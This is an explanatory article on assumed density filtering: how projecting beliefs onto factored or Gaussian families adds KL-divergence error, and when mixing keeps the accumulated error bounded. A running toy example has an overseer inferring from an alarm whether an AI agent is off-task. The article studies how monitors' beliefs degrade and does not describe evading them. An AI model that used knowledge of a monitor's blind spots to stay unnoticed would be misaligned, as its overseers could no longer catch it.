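# How approximation error builds up when an overseer keeps simplifying its beliefs

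## What does it mean to project a belief onto a simpler model?

An overseer is a person, team or program that watches a system. It usually cannot directly observe the facts that matter most, such as whether a pump is wearing out or whether an AI agent is still working on the task its users set. These facts make up the system's hidden state. The overseer's belief is a probability distribution over the hidden state, and the overseer revises this belief using indirect evidence from sensors, logs or alarms.

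Bayes' rule gives the correct revision, but in most realistic systems the correct belief soon becomes too large to store. Overseers therefore simplify the belief after each revision by replacing it with the nearest one that fits in memory, and the next revision starts from the replacement. Each replacement adds a little error. A monitor that runs for a year may make millions of replacements, so the size of any one error matters less than whether later steps reduce it or compound it.

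### Updating a belief exactly

*Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller 2013, dating from 1998) describes the exact procedure for updating beliefs about a system that moves between a finite number of states in discrete time steps. The procedure assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, and that each piece of evidence depends only on the state at that moment. Under these assumptions, the exact current belief contains everything in the past record that is relevant to the future, so an overseer that kept this belief could delete its logs without making its predictions worse.

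Each update has two steps. The overseer first predicts how the system will have moved since the last look. Write b(s) for the probability it now gives to state s, and T(s → s′) for the chance that the system goes from s to s′ in one time step. The predicted belief is

b⁻(s′) = Σₛ b(s) · T(s → s′)

Then some evidence e arrives, and the overseer conditions on it. If O(e | s′) is the chance of seeing e when the state is s′, Bayes' rule gives

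b⁺(s′) = b⁻(s′) · O(e | s′) / Σᵤ b⁻(u) · O(e | u)

The denominator is the total probability of the evidence, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one. An overseer that repeats the two steps without simplifying holds the exact posterior, which is the belief that Bayes' rule gives from all the evidence so far. When the hidden state is static, the predict step leaves the belief unchanged.

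In a small example, an overseer watches an AI agent through an alarm. The overseer can't see whether the agent is off-task (A) or whether the agent's log is faulty (B), and neither fact changes over time. A and B are independent, and each has probability 0.1. The alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if A, B or both are true, and with probability 0.1 if neither is. The alarm sounds once.

| Hidden state | Belief before | Chance of an alarm | Product | Exact posterior |
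|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.321 |
| A alone | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.321 |
| B alone | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.321 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.036 |

The products sum to 0.252, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The probability that the agent is off-task, with or without a faulty log, has risen from 0.1 to 0.357. The alarm has also made the two facts dependent. Learning that the log is faulty would now make it less likely that the agent is off-task, because the fault alone would explain the alarm.

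### Why the exact belief outgrows its store

A full belief about two yes-or-no facts takes four probabilities, and each additional fact doubles that number, so thirty facts take more than a billion. If the facts were independent, thirty probabilities would be enough, one for each fact. The number of probabilities needed for an exact belief therefore depends heavily on whether the facts stay independent.

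Variables that start out independent rarely stay that way. Boyen and Koller draw a small network of initially independent variables with only a few direct links between them. By the third time step, every variable is correlated with every other, even if the overseer sees no evidence. With evidence, this happens by the second. If X affects Y at the next step, the later values of X and Y are correlated because both depend on the earlier value of X. Any variable that Y affects becomes correlated with them one step later. Evidence that depends on several facts at once also correlates those facts directly, as the alarm did. A belief avoids this spread of correlations only when the system splits into parts that never influence one another. Weak links don't reduce the storage needed, because an exact belief has to record weak correlations as well as strong ones.

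An exact belief can become too complex even when there is only one unknown. *Expectation Propagation for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Minka, 2013; first published in 2001) gives an example with one unknown position and a series of readings, some from the target and some from unrelated clutter. The overseer cannot tell which are which. There are 2ⁿ ways to sort n readings into the two kinds, and the exact belief contains one Gaussian, or bell curve, for each way. With twenty readings, it contains over a million Gaussians.

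A more recent example is *Online Inference for Dynamic Categorical Regression* (Rimella, Fasano and Rebaudo, 2026), which uses people's choices, for instance on a booking website, to track how their preferences drift. The paper derives a formula for the exact belief, which most problems don't allow. But one dimension of the formula grows with every recorded choice, across all people, and the paper found that sampling from the belief becomes infeasible once that dimension exceeds a few hundred.

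If a system is linear and all its noise is Gaussian, the exact belief remains a single Gaussian, and the Kalman filter can update its mean and variance without approximation. An exact belief is also easy to track when the system has only a few possible states. In almost all other cases, the overseer has to simplify its belief.

### The nearest belief the overseer can store

Projecting a belief means replacing it with the nearest member of a belief family, the restricted set of distributions that the overseer can store. The overseer fixes this family in advance. It might be all single Gaussians, all mixtures of at most five Gaussians, or all factored beliefs, which treat parts of the hidden state as independent and so store no correlation between them.

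"Nearest" needs a measure, and the usual choice is the KL divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σₛ p(s) · ln[p(s) / q(s)]

Here p is the reference distribution and q is the approximation. D(p‖q) is measured in nats and is zero only if the two agree. It can be read as a forecaster's penalty. Suppose states occur with the frequencies in p, and a forecaster who announces q is scored by the logarithm of the probability q gave to the state that occurred. Then D(p‖q) is the average score the forecaster loses by announcing q instead of p.

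The divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. From here on, projection takes p to be the belief being simplified. The divergence is then infinite if q gives zero probability to a state that has positive probability under p, so the nearest q gives every such state positive probability too.

For factored beliefs the minimum is easy to find. Take two facts A and B, let p_A and p_B be the separate (or "marginal") distributions of each under p, and let q be any factored belief with parts q_A and q_B. The logarithm splits into a sum, and averaging it over p gives

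D(p‖q) = D(p‖p_A·p_B) + D(p_A‖q_A) + D(p_B‖q_B)

The overseer's choice of q does not affect the first term. The other two are never negative, and both are zero when q_A = p_A and q_B = p_B. So the nearest factored belief keeps the original probability of each fact and multiplies the two together.

In the worked example, A and B each have probability 0.357 after the alarm. The factored belief that replaces the exact posterior therefore gives 0.643 × 0.643 = 0.413 to neither, 0.230 to A alone, 0.230 to B alone and 0.128 to both. The overseer now stores two numbers instead of three and drops the correlation between A and B. Its probability that the agent is off-task stays the same, but its probability that both things have gone wrong at once rises from the exact 0.036 to 0.128.

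Other families follow the same pattern. The nearest Gaussian is the one with the same mean and variance as the original. Minka (2001), in *A family of algorithms for approximate Bayesian inference*, describes projection in general as preserving a fixed list of averages. A richer family preserves a longer list. Its only drawback is the extra computation, because it can't overfit a target that is a known distribution rather than a noisy sample.

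### The ADF loop

Assumed density filtering (ADF) puts these pieces together. The overseer starts with a stored belief from the family and then repeats the following:

1. Predict: carry the stored belief forward through the transition formula.
2. Condition: apply Bayes' rule to the next piece of evidence.
3. Project: find the member of the belief family with the smallest KL divergence from the result.
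4. Store that member, discard both the evidence and the unprojected belief, and return to step 1.

After the first round, step 2 correctly updates a belief that has already been simplified, so the result is no longer the exact posterior. The per-step error is what a single pass through step 3 adds. The accumulated error is the distance between the stored belief after many rounds and the exact posterior that an overseer with unlimited memory would hold by then. An overseer can often estimate the per-step error, because it briefly has access to the beliefs from before and after step 3, but it can hardly ever measure the accumulated error, because it never computes that posterior.

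The overseer can usually carry out step 2 without writing out the full distribution, which was too big to store, because it needs only the averages that will survive the projection. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2023) describes rating systems for competitive sports, which almost always use factored beliefs about the players' skills. A match involves two players, so its result changes only the beliefs about those two, even if the system rates thousands. *Streaming Variational Inference for Bayesian Nonparametric Mixture Models* (Tank, Foti and Fox, 2015) uses a version of the loop to sort 300,000 New York Times articles into clusters. The method keeps running totals and never goes back to an old article.

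Researchers in at least three fields arrived at this procedure separately. In control engineering, Kushner's 1967 report, *Approximations to Optimal Non-Linear Filters*, dealt with signals that evolve continuously under heavy noise. The exact filter is generally an endless chain of equations: the one for the mean involves the variance, the one for the variance involves the third moment, and so on. Kushner picked a density with a fixed number of parameters and "arbitrarily" supposed that it was the true one at that moment. With a Gaussian, for example, the third moment about the mean becomes zero and the fourth becomes three times the square of the variance, which ends the chain. He could say little in theory about how good the resulting filters were, and compared them by simulation. *Linking Path-Dependent and Stochastic Volatility Models* (2025), a paper in mathematical finance, credits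 him with the groundwork.

Statisticians met the problem in networks that mix categories with measurements. *Propagation of Probabilities, Means, and Variances in Mixed Graphical Association Models* (Lauritzen, 1992) gives the example of a waste incinerator, where an overseer observes the smoke's darkness and carbon dioxide content and wants to infer the current emission of heavy metals. In AI, Boyen and Koller tried factored beliefs on models of a water purification plant and of freeway traffic, and asked whether repeated approximation would let errors build up out of control.

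Minka pointed out that "online Bayesian learning", "moment matching" and "weak marginalization" were all names for the same method. He used the name from control theory, assumed-density filtering. He then extended the method into expectation propagation, which goes back over old evidence and revises what each piece contributed.

### Three gaps

An overseer's belief can be wrong because of the projection, because the overseer has little evidence, or because it has misunderstood the system. These errors need different remedies, but they can look alike to an outside observer.

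Projection creates a gap between the stored belief and the exact posterior, which more memory or a better-chosen family narrows. There is also a gap between the exact posterior and the truth when evidence is thin, and it would be just as large for an overseer with perfect memory. Suppose the agent in the example is on task, its log is sound and the alarm was false. The exact posterior gives this true state a probability of just 0.321, and only further evidence can improve on that.

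The stored belief gives the same state 0.413, so here the cruder belief happens to be closer to the truth. If the agent had been off-task with a sound log, the stored belief would have been further from the truth, giving that state 0.230 where the exact posterior gives 0.321. A single outcome therefore cannot show whether a projection did harm, which is why accumulated error is measured against the exact posterior.

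Finally, the overseer's hypotheses may not include the true explanation, a problem statisticians call misspecification. Suppose a network outage repeatedly sets off the alarm while the agent and the log are both fine. The overseer's model doesn't include outages, so after enough alarms even a perfect Bayesian using that model would become convinced that the agent or the log was at fault. Misspecification differs from the limits of the belief family, which restrict how the overseer may spread probability over its hypotheses. A factored belief still allows all four combinations of A and B, but when the model is misspecified, the right explanation isn't among them.

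*Generalized Variational Inference* (Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, 2019) makes a related division among three assumptions behind the standard Bayesian posterior: a prior worth using, a correct model of how the evidence arises, and unlimited computing power. ADF drops only the last. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) similarly divides the errors of trained models in physics into those from imperfect optimisation, limited data and a hypothesis space that leaves out the truth, but cautions that these are not strictly separable in practice. An overseer's errors are not strictly separable either, because each projection changes the belief that the next piece of evidence will update.

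## How much does one projection lose?

A projection preserves some features of a belief exactly and discards others. The belief family and the direction in which the overseer measures KL divergence determine which features are preserved. For factored beliefs, a formula also gives the size of the loss. In the alarm example, the loss is about 0.090 nats, and the harm becomes visible only when someone checks the log.

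### Matching averages

Gaussians, factored beliefs and many other common families are exponential families, which means that every member has the form

q(s) = exp(θ·T(s) − A(θ))

T(s) is a fixed list of statistics, which are numbers computed from the state s. The weights θ pick out one member of the family, and A(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. For a Gaussian over a position x, the statistics are x and x². For a factored belief about yes-or-no facts, each fact has one statistic, equal to 1 if the fact is true and 0 if false. Mixtures of Gaussians don't have this form, so the result below doesn't cover them.

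Let p be the belief that the overseer wants to simplify, and write E_p[T] for the averages of the statistics under p. Substituting the formula for q into the KL divergence gives

D(p‖q) = Σₛ p(s) · ln p(s) + A(θ) − θ·E_p[T]

Only the last two terms depend on θ. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), a paper on approximate inference, finds the minimum by differentiating. The slope of A is E_q[T], so the slope of the whole expression is E_q[T] − E_p[T]. This is zero when p and q give the statistics the same averages. Because A is convex, that point is the minimum, so the nearest member of the family is the one whose averages match p's.

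Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, reaches the same result without calculus. For any two members q₁ and q₂, ln(q₁/q₂) is a constant plus a weighted sum of the statistics, so its average depends only on the averages of the statistics. If q₁ matches p, then ln(q₁/q₂) has the same average under p as under q₁. Under p that average is D(p‖q₂) − D(p‖q₁), and under q₁ it is D(q₁‖q₂). Hence

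D(p‖q₂) = D(p‖q₁) + D(q₁‖q₂)

This is called the Pythagorean identity because the divergences add up like the squared sides of a right-angled triangle. It implies that q₁ is nearer to p than any other member, and that an overseer that stores q₂ instead loses an extra D(q₁‖q₂). As Dymetman notes, the argument assumes that a matching member exists. A belief with infinite variance, for instance, has no nearest Gaussian.

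An overseer can thus find the nearest belief by solving one equation per statistic, without computing a divergence. *On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction* (2026) uses this to approximate a distribution when only its averages are available. But measuring how far the nearest belief is from p requires knowing more about p than these averages.

### The opposite direction

Variational methods, a popular class of approximations in machine learning, usually minimise D(q‖p) instead. This divergence is large when the approximation q gives probability to a state that is nearly impossible under p, whereas D(p‖q) is large when q gives little probability to a state that is likely under p.

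*Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) illustrates the difference with two yes-or-no variables, where x is 1 with probability 3/4 and y always equals x. The factored belief that minimises D(p‖q) keeps the probability of 3/4 for each variable. It gives 9/16 to both being 1, 1/16 to both being 0, and the remaining 3/8 to combinations that cannot occur. Minimising D(q‖p) rules out giving any probability to those combinations. A factored belief can only avoid them by putting all its probability on a single state, and the best choice is the state where both variables are 1. This raises the probability that x is 1 from 3/4 to 1, even though adding y provided no information about x.

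Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, prove that this happens more generally. If two explanations lie far apart along at least two coordinates, any factored belief that minimises D(q‖p) puts almost all its probability on one of them, whatever algorithm finds the minimum. If the two don't overlap at all and each is factored, the belief switches from one to the other when their weights cross one half. In that case, an overseer with a 51–49 belief would store only the first explanation, and a slight shift in the evidence would make it store only the second.

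Even with a single explanation, a factored belief has to misstate something if the quantities are correlated. In *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024) prove that it can then match at most one of three things: the variance of each quantity, its precision (for Gaussians, how little it would vary if the other quantities were known) or the overall spread. For Gaussians, minimizing D(p‖q) matches the variances and minimizing D(q‖p) matches the precisions. Suppose two quantities each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Minimizing D(q‖p) shrinks both variances to 0.19. Minimizing D(p‖q) leaves them at 1 but exaggerates the overall spread, because it treats combinations that the correlation makes unlikely as plausible.

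Which distortion is worse depends on how the overseer uses its beliefs. An overseer that mainly reports on facts one at a time has good reason to prefer D(p‖q), the direction ADF uses. In the alarm example, where all four states remain possible, using the opposite direction causes only a small error, lowering the probability that the agent is off-task from 0.357 to 0.327.

### What a factored belief loses

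When the overseer projects onto factored beliefs, the unavoidable loss is D(p‖p_A·p_B). This quantity is the mutual information between A and B: the amount, in nats, that learning one fact would on average reveal about the other. It is zero only if the two are independent. After the alarm it is

0.321 · ln(0.321/0.413) + 2 × 0.321 · ln(0.321/0.230) + 0.036 · ln(0.036/0.128) ≈ 0.090

The projection leaves the probability of A at 0.357, so before anyone checks the log, the overseer still gives the exact probability that the agent is off-task.

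| Probability that the agent is off-task | Before the check | Log faulty | Log sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.357 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Projected belief | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.357 |

If the log is faulty, the fault fully accounts for the alarm, and the exact probability that the agent is off-task returns to its original 0.10. If the log is sound, only a false alarm or an off-task agent could have caused the alarm, and the probability rises to 0.50. The projected belief treats the log and the agent as independent, so its probability stays at 0.357 in both cases.

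The 0.090 nats are exactly the expected error from this failure. The projected belief about the agent is 0.176 nats from the exact one if the log is faulty and 0.043 nats from it if the log is sound. Weighting these errors by the probabilities of the two cases, 0.357 and 0.643, gives 0.090. Whether an error of this size leads to a wrong decision depends on what the overseer has to decide.

Boyen and Koller (1999), in *Exploiting the Architecture of Dynamic Systems*, extend the formula to any number of groups of variables. They split the groups into two sets, then keep splitting each set until every group stands alone. The total loss is the sum of the mutual information between the two sides of each split. With three groups A, B and C, it is the mutual information between C and the pair (A, B), plus the mutual information between A and B. The proof applies the two-part formula at each split,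 and the individual groups add no further loss because the projection preserves the belief within each one. If two groups share a variable, their term becomes the mutual information between them given that variable.

An overseer should therefore divide a system where the parts carry little information about each other. In earlier experiments, Boyen and Koller compared three ways of dividing a ten-variable model of freeway traffic. Two groups of five variables, which followed the model's structure, gave an average error of 0.0006 nats relative to exact inference. Dividing these further into four groups raised the error to 0.015. Three groups that ignored the structure gave 0.13, more than two hundred times the error of the best division. The two worse divisions gained little speed, running about 20 times faster than exact inference, compared with 15 times for the best. The error figures are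 accumulated errors, so they also reflect how quickly earlier errors faded under each division.

### Weak links and occasional strong ones

The mutual-information formula needs the updated belief, which the overseer has only once the system is running. A designer would like to predict the loss from the way the system behaves. Boyen and Koller do this by applying the mixing rate to influence between groups. Let γ(i→j) be the smallest share of probability that group j's next states are sure to have in common when group i starts in two different states and everything else starts the same. If i hardly affects j, this number is close to 1. When the stored belief treats the two groups as independent, the mutual information that one predict step creates between them is at most

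3 · ln N · (1 − min[γ(i→j), γ(j→i)])

where N is the number of joint states of the two groups. The bound goes to zero as the influence does, which supports the intuition that weakly linked parts are safe to separate.

As a numerical estimate, though, the bound is very loose. Suppose that in a changing version of the alarm example, a faulty log raises the chance that the agent is off-task at the next step from 0.10 to 0.11, and neither otherwise influences the other. Then γ is 0.99, N is 4, and the bound is 0.042 nats. If the log stays as it is and has a 0.1 chance of being faulty, the true mutual information is about 0.00005 nats. For two groups of equal size, the bound adds information only if both rates exceed 5/6, because below that it is weaker than the limit already set by the groups' size.

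The bound also covers only the correlation that the system's own movement creates. In the original alarm example, A and B don't influence each other, so the bound is zero, yet the alarm makes them dependent. A designer who looked only at how the parts interact would miss this dependence, so they would also need to check which evidence depends on several parts at once.

Sometimes two parts are strongly correlated only because both depend on a third. Cars on a freeway all slow down in heavy traffic, and share prices move with the market. Boyen and Koller suggest keeping the common factor in both groups, so that the stored belief treats the cars as independent given the traffic. Their bound for this case adds a term for how unpredictably the common factor changes from one step to the next, so the method suits factors that change slowly. In the earlier tests on a water purification plant, overlapping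 groups cut Boyen and Koller's average error from 0.006 to 0.0015 nats and raised the time per step from 0.19 to 0.47 seconds, compared with 6.02 seconds for exact inference. The overlapping groups were also larger than the separate ones, which probably accounts for part of the improvement.

Other systems interact weakly most of the time and strongly now and then. Two cars may have little effect on each other until one cuts in front of the other. Dropping the correlation at that moment would be costly, but storing the joint state of every pair of cars that might ever meet would take too much memory. The 1999 paper's solution is to merge the two groups when a strong interaction occurs, keep their joint belief for d steps and then separate them again. The bound on the loss at separation has one part proportional to

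(1 − γᵢ)^d · (1 − γⱼ)^d

where γᵢ and γⱼ are the rates at which each group forgets its own past. If both are 0.2, this part falls to about 1% of its initial size in ten steps. Another part comes from the continuing weak interaction and doesn't shrink with waiting.

The analysis assumes that the overseer can tell when a strong interaction happens. A sensor might pick up a car's indicator light, or the overseer's own action might have caused the interaction. Otherwise, before separating the groups, the overseer can calculate the loss this would cause, which works in general but takes a lot of computation. Waiting also helps only if the influence of the groups' past states fades. In the alarm example neither fact changes, so both rates are zero and the correlation would matter as much after a thousand steps as after one.

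### The loss an overseer can compute and the loss that counts

The figure of 0.090 nats compares the stored belief with the one that the overseer held just before projecting. After the first alarm, that earlier belief was still the exact posterior. From the second round on, the overseer projects a belief that already contains an error, and there are two ways to measure what the projection adds. Write p for the updated belief, q for its projection and π for the exact posterior:

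explicit error = Σₛ p(s) · ln[p(s)/q(s)] = D(p‖q)

implicit error = Σₛ π(s) · ln[p(s)/q(s)] = D(π‖q) − D(π‖p)

The explicit error averages the log ratio over the overseer's own belief, and the implicit error averages the same ratio over the exact posterior π. The theory requires the implicit error because the accumulated error after a projection equals the accumulated error before it plus the implicit error. Explicit errors don't add up this way. The bound on accumulated error in the next section therefore assumes a limit on the implicit error, which the overseer cannot compute because it never has π.

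A second reading from the same alarm shows how far apart the two can be.

| Second reading | Exact probability of A | Stored probability of A | Explicit error | Implicit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.50 | 0.565 | 0.121 | 0.280 |
| Silence | 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.028 | −0.028 |

If the alarm sounds again, the projection adds more than twice as much error as the overseer's own measure indicates. The first projection preserved the probability of A, but the stored belief gave too much weight to A and B both being true, so the second alarm makes the probability of A wrong as well. If the alarm stays silent instead, that exactly cancels the first alarm and makes A and B independent again in the exact posterior. The overseer's updated belief still contains a spurious correlation, and dropping it brings the belief closer to the exact posterior, so the implicit error is negative.

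Boyen and Koller expected the two measures to be close whenever the overseer's belief is close to the exact posterior, and they were still working on a formal version of that claim. The example shows that the belief has to be very close to the posterior, because a single earlier projection is enough to make the two measures differ.

An overseer can at least compute an upper bound on the implicit error. Boyen and Koller point out in their earlier paper that this error is an average of ln[p(s)/q(s)] over all states, so it can never exceed the largest of those values. After the second alarm the bound is 0.389 nats, above the true error of 0.280. The bound can be loose, though. After the first alarm it was 0.336 nats, nearly four times the actual loss.

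The same obstacle appears in filters for systems that move continuously between readings. *Conjugate continuous-discrete projection filter via sparse-grid quadrature* (Emzir, Sawlan and El Ferik, 2026) bounds the total error during the predict step by the sum of two parts. The filter can compute the first part, which is the error that would arise over the next instant if the stored belief were correct now. The second part depends on the true distribution and may be impossible to compute. Adding a genuinely new statistic to the belief family always reduces the first part, but the proof doesn't extend to the second.

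### Pruned hypotheses

Many overseers save memory more crudely, by setting the probability of unlikely hypotheses to zero. Minimising D(p‖q) never assigns zero probability to a hypothesis that has positive probability under p, because the divergence would then be infinite.

Pruning looks harmless by other measures. *Labeled Random Finite Sets and the Bayes Multi-Target Tracking Filter* (2013) covers tracking several moving objects at once, where the number of hypotheses grows faster than exponentially. It measures the error from pruning as the total absolute difference between the full and pruned distributions, and shows that discarding the hypotheses with the smallest weights minimises it. In the alarm example, an overseer might prune the state in which the agent is off-task and the log is faulty, which has a probability of 0.036. The total absolute difference would then be only 0.071, out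 of a maximum of 2.

If the log proves faulty, the exact probability that the agent is off-task is 0.10, but the pruned belief puts it at zero. Bayes' rule multiplies that zero, so no later evidence against the agent can raise it. If the evidence is impossible under every remaining hypothesis, the rule divides zero by zero and gives no answer. The factored belief was also wrong after the log check, at 0.357, but further evidence could still correct it. To avoid zeros that evidence cannot change, the statistician Dennis Lindley advised keeping a little probability even for the moon being made of green cheese, in case astronauts came back with samples.

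The alternative is to merge hypotheses, replacing two with one that has their combined average and spread. *Adaptive mixture approximation for target tracking in clutter* (2022) favors merging and calls pruning "a destructive practice" because it loses the information in the discarded hypotheses. Its filter still prunes some hypotheses, however. Merging two unlikely hypotheses that lie far apart produces one that is very broad and still unlikely, and the filter removes these with a threshold that takes breadth into account.

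A pruned hypothesis can regain probability through change in the system, but not through evidence. If an on-task agent might drift off task at any moment, the next predict step gives the deleted off-task state some probability again. In the alarm example neither fact ever changes, so the deletion is permanent.

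## Why can the total error stay bounded over any length of time?

When a system changes at random, its past matters less, which reduces the errors in a stored belief. An overseer that was wrong about yesterday's state is therefore less wrong about today's. The same random changes can restore probability to a pruned hypothesis. Each projection adds a new error, but the total stays bounded if every step also removes a fixed share of the accumulated error. Boyen and Koller proved a result of this kind in 1998 for systems with a finite number of states.

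### How fast a system forgets

In the alarm example, neither fact changed. Suppose instead that before every reading, A has a 0.3 chance of starting afresh, which makes it true with probability 0.1 whatever it was before. Otherwise it stays the same. B behaves the same way, independently of A. An agent that is off-task now will be off-task at the next reading with probability 0.73, compared with 0.03 for an agent that is on task now.

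The mixing rate measures how much of the past such a step is sure to erase. It is the smallest share of probability that any two starting states have in common one step later:

γ = min over s₁, s₂ of Σ_{s′} min[T(s₁ → s′), T(s₂ → s′)]

A has only two starting states. Both give "true" a probability of at least 0.03 at the next step, and both give "false" at least 0.27, so γ is 0.3, which is exactly the chance of a fresh start. A static fact has a mixing rate of 0, and a fact whose next value doesn't depend on its present one has a mixing rate of 1.

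Take two beliefs p and q and carry both through the same predict step to get p′ and q′. The contraction theorem states that

D(p′‖q′) ≤ (1 − γ) · D(p‖q)

For KL divergence, researchers had previously known only that applying the same transition to two beliefs never increases it and that, in a broad class of systems, repeated transitions eventually drive it to zero. Neither fact limits the total error when every step adds more. Researchers did know a rate at which transitions shrink the Euclidean distance between beliefs, but conditioning on evidence can enlarge that distance by any factor, and in some cases every possible reading enlarges it.

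The proof splits the predict step into two stages. In the first stage, the system jumps with probability γ to an extra state c, which carries no information about where the system came from. Otherwise it stays where it was. Both beliefs now give c probability γ, so c adds γ · ln(γ/γ) = 0 to the divergence. Every other state s has probability (1 − γ)·p(s) under one belief and (1 − γ)·q(s) under the other. The factor (1 − γ) cancels inside the logarithm but remains in the weight in front, so the divergence after the first stage is exactly (1 − γ) · D(p‖q). The second stage completes the move by applying the same random rule to both beliefs, which cannot increase the divergence.

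In the alarm example, the first stage is the chance of a fresh start. Most systems have no such event built in. The main part of the proof shows that an equivalent pair of stages always exists. Boyen and Koller construct the stages separately for each pair of beliefs, so that the two stages together produce exactly p′ and q′.

### Adding up the errors

The overseer also conditions on evidence. A single reading can push the two beliefs further apart, but readings don't do so on average, when each is weighted by its probability under the exact posterior. Before a reading arrives, each belief implies a joint distribution over the state and the reading. Both use the same formula for how states produce readings, so the divergence between the joint distributions equals the divergence between the beliefs. It also equals the divergence between the two predictions of the reading plus the average divergence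 between the beliefs once the reading is known. The first term is never negative, so the average divergence after the reading can't exceed the divergence before it.

Let Eₜ be the expected accumulated error after t steps, and suppose that no projection adds more than ε. Then

Eₜ ≤ (1 − γ) · Eₜ₋₁ + ε

An overseer that starts with the correct belief therefore has

Eₜ ≤ ε · [1 + (1 − γ) + (1 − γ)² + …] ≤ ε/γ

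The bound doesn't depend on t because the error can grow only until the amount that fades at each step equals the amount a projection adds, which happens at ε/γ. With a mixing rate of 0.3, the limit is about 3.3 times the per-step error, and an error made ten steps ago keeps less than 3% of its original size. With a mixing rate of 0.001, the limit is a thousand times the per-step error.

If an overseer updates twice as often, the system usually has half as long to change between projections, so γ falls by about half. The bound on the total error then gets worse unless the per-step error also falls by half.

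The theorem also holds when the transition formula differs from step to step, provided that each version mixes at a rate of at least γ. A bound on the error in the joint belief also covers the error about any single fact. Because contraction works on any two beliefs, however far apart, even a large error after a strange run of evidence will tend to fade.

Some of the conditions are demanding, though. ε is a limit on the implicit error, which the overseer can't compute. The overseer must also have the right formulas for how the system moves and how evidence arises, since a wrong transition model would add errors that the bound doesn't include. The theorem bounds only the average error over all the evidence the system might produce, so the error on a particular run can be much larger.

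### Why the guarantee collapses for many variables

The contraction theorem applies to any finite system, but the mixing rate of a large system can be tiny even when each of its parts changes quickly. Boyen and Koller consider N yes-or-no variables, each of which flips independently with probability δ at every step. Each variable has a mixing rate of 2δ, but the mixing rate of the whole system is at most (4δ)^(N/2). With thirty variables and δ = 0.05, the rate is 0.1 for each variable and below 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for the whole system.

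This is a real effect and not just a weakness of the definition. Suppose the exact posterior assigns probability 1 to all thirty variables being 0, while the stored belief gives some probability to all of them being 1. After one step, a few variables will have flipped in each case, so the state will still be mostly zeros or mostly ones. For both starting points to lead to the same state, every variable would have to flip in one case or the other. The two beliefs therefore disagree almost as much as before.

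A factored belief avoids this problem because it can't represent such an all-or-nothing suspicion. If the parts of the system change independently and the stored belief treats them as independent, the divergence contracts at the rate of the slowest part, however many parts there are. This holds whatever correlations the exact posterior contains, which is useful because the overseer can choose only the form of the stored belief.

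The reason is easiest to see when facts start afresh. If q is factored, D(p‖q) is a sum with one term per fact. Each term is the average error in q's probability for that fact, given the facts earlier in the list. When a fact starts afresh, its term drops to zero and the other terms don't grow. Each term survives with probability at most 1 − γ, so the total shrinks by at least a fraction γ. If q is correlated, a single surviving fact may be enough to reveal all the others, and the argument fails.

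The joint mixing rate of A and B is 0.132, because a step can start with both true or both false. With a factored belief, the guaranteed rate goes back up to 0.3.

Parts that influence one another forget more slowly. Suppose that each part depends on at most r parts and influences at most q parts, counting itself both times, and that each mixes at a rate of at least γ. If the stored belief is factored along the same lines, the divergence contracts at a rate of at least

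γ* = (γ/r)^q

Incoming and outgoing links affect the guaranteed rate differently. A part that depends on r others loses the influence of its inputs as a group, so the proof has to divide its mixing rate among them. A part's old value stops affecting the system only when it no longer affects any of the q parts it influences, so the proof multiplies the chances of that happening for each one. With γ = 0.3 and r = q = 2, the guaranteed rate falls from 0.3 to 0.0225, and with r = q = 3 it falls to 0.001.

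*Factored Filtering of Continuous-Time Systems* (Celikkaya, Shelton and Lam, 2012) avoids the exponent in extending the theory to systems that can change at any moment, one variable at a time. Its guaranteed rate for one jump doesn't depend on how many links the variables have. The rate does fall in inverse proportion to the number of variables, but a system with more variables also makes more jumps in the same period, which offsets the loss. The paper's general limit on the error one projection adds is (n − 1) · ln(1/η), where n is the number of variables and η is the smallest probability that the belief gives to any value of a single variable. This limit is crude, since with ten variables and η = 0.01 it allows an error of about 41 nats per projection.

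### The alarm example with changing facts

Suppose that the alarm sounds at every reading, and compare an exact overseer with one that projects onto factored beliefs each time.

| Alarms in a row | Exact probability of A | Stored probability of A | Accumulated error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.483 | 0.519 | 0.281 |
| 3 | 0.510 | 0.585 | 0.357 |
| 5 | 0.519 | 0.619 | 0.374 |
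| Very many | 0.523 | 0.625 | 0.365 |

The stored probability that the agent is off-task becomes too high. The error peaks after about five alarms, then falls slightly and stays at about 0.10.

Once the error has settled, every round repeats the same cycle. The predict step cuts the error from 0.365 to 0.100 nats, a 73% reduction, compared with the 30% that the theorem guarantees. The next alarm raises it to 0.132. The projection then adds 0.234, returning it to 0.365.

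The alarm raises the error because it gives more weight to the states the two beliefs disagree about. If the reading had been silence, the error before projection would have fallen from 0.100 to 0.032. The average error over the two readings, weighted by their probabilities, is just under 0.100, which is consistent with the argument about conditioning.

Long runs of alarms are also unlikely. Starting from the original probabilities, the system produces ten alarms in a row about 0.6% of the time, and twenty in a row about once in 8,000 attempts. The theorem concerns the average error over all sequences, which is much lower. Two alarms in a row leave an error of 0.281 nats, but they occur only 13% of the time, and the average over the four possible pairs of readings is 0.041 nats. Even after a very long run of alarms, a single silent reading reduces the error to 0.004 nats. The exact probability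 of A is then 0.124, and the stored probability is 0.143.

The bound is loose here too. The projection after the third alarm adds 0.257 nats, so ε must be at least that large, which makes ε/γ at least 0.86 nats. That is more than twice the worst error in the table, which is far above the average.

### What happened in the tests

Boyen and Koller could measure the accumulated error directly because both of their test models were small enough for exact inference. They ran the overseer for 1,000 steps on the freeway model, divided into its two groups of five variables. The error averaged 0.0007 nats and showed no upward trend, with occasional spikes of up to 0.065.

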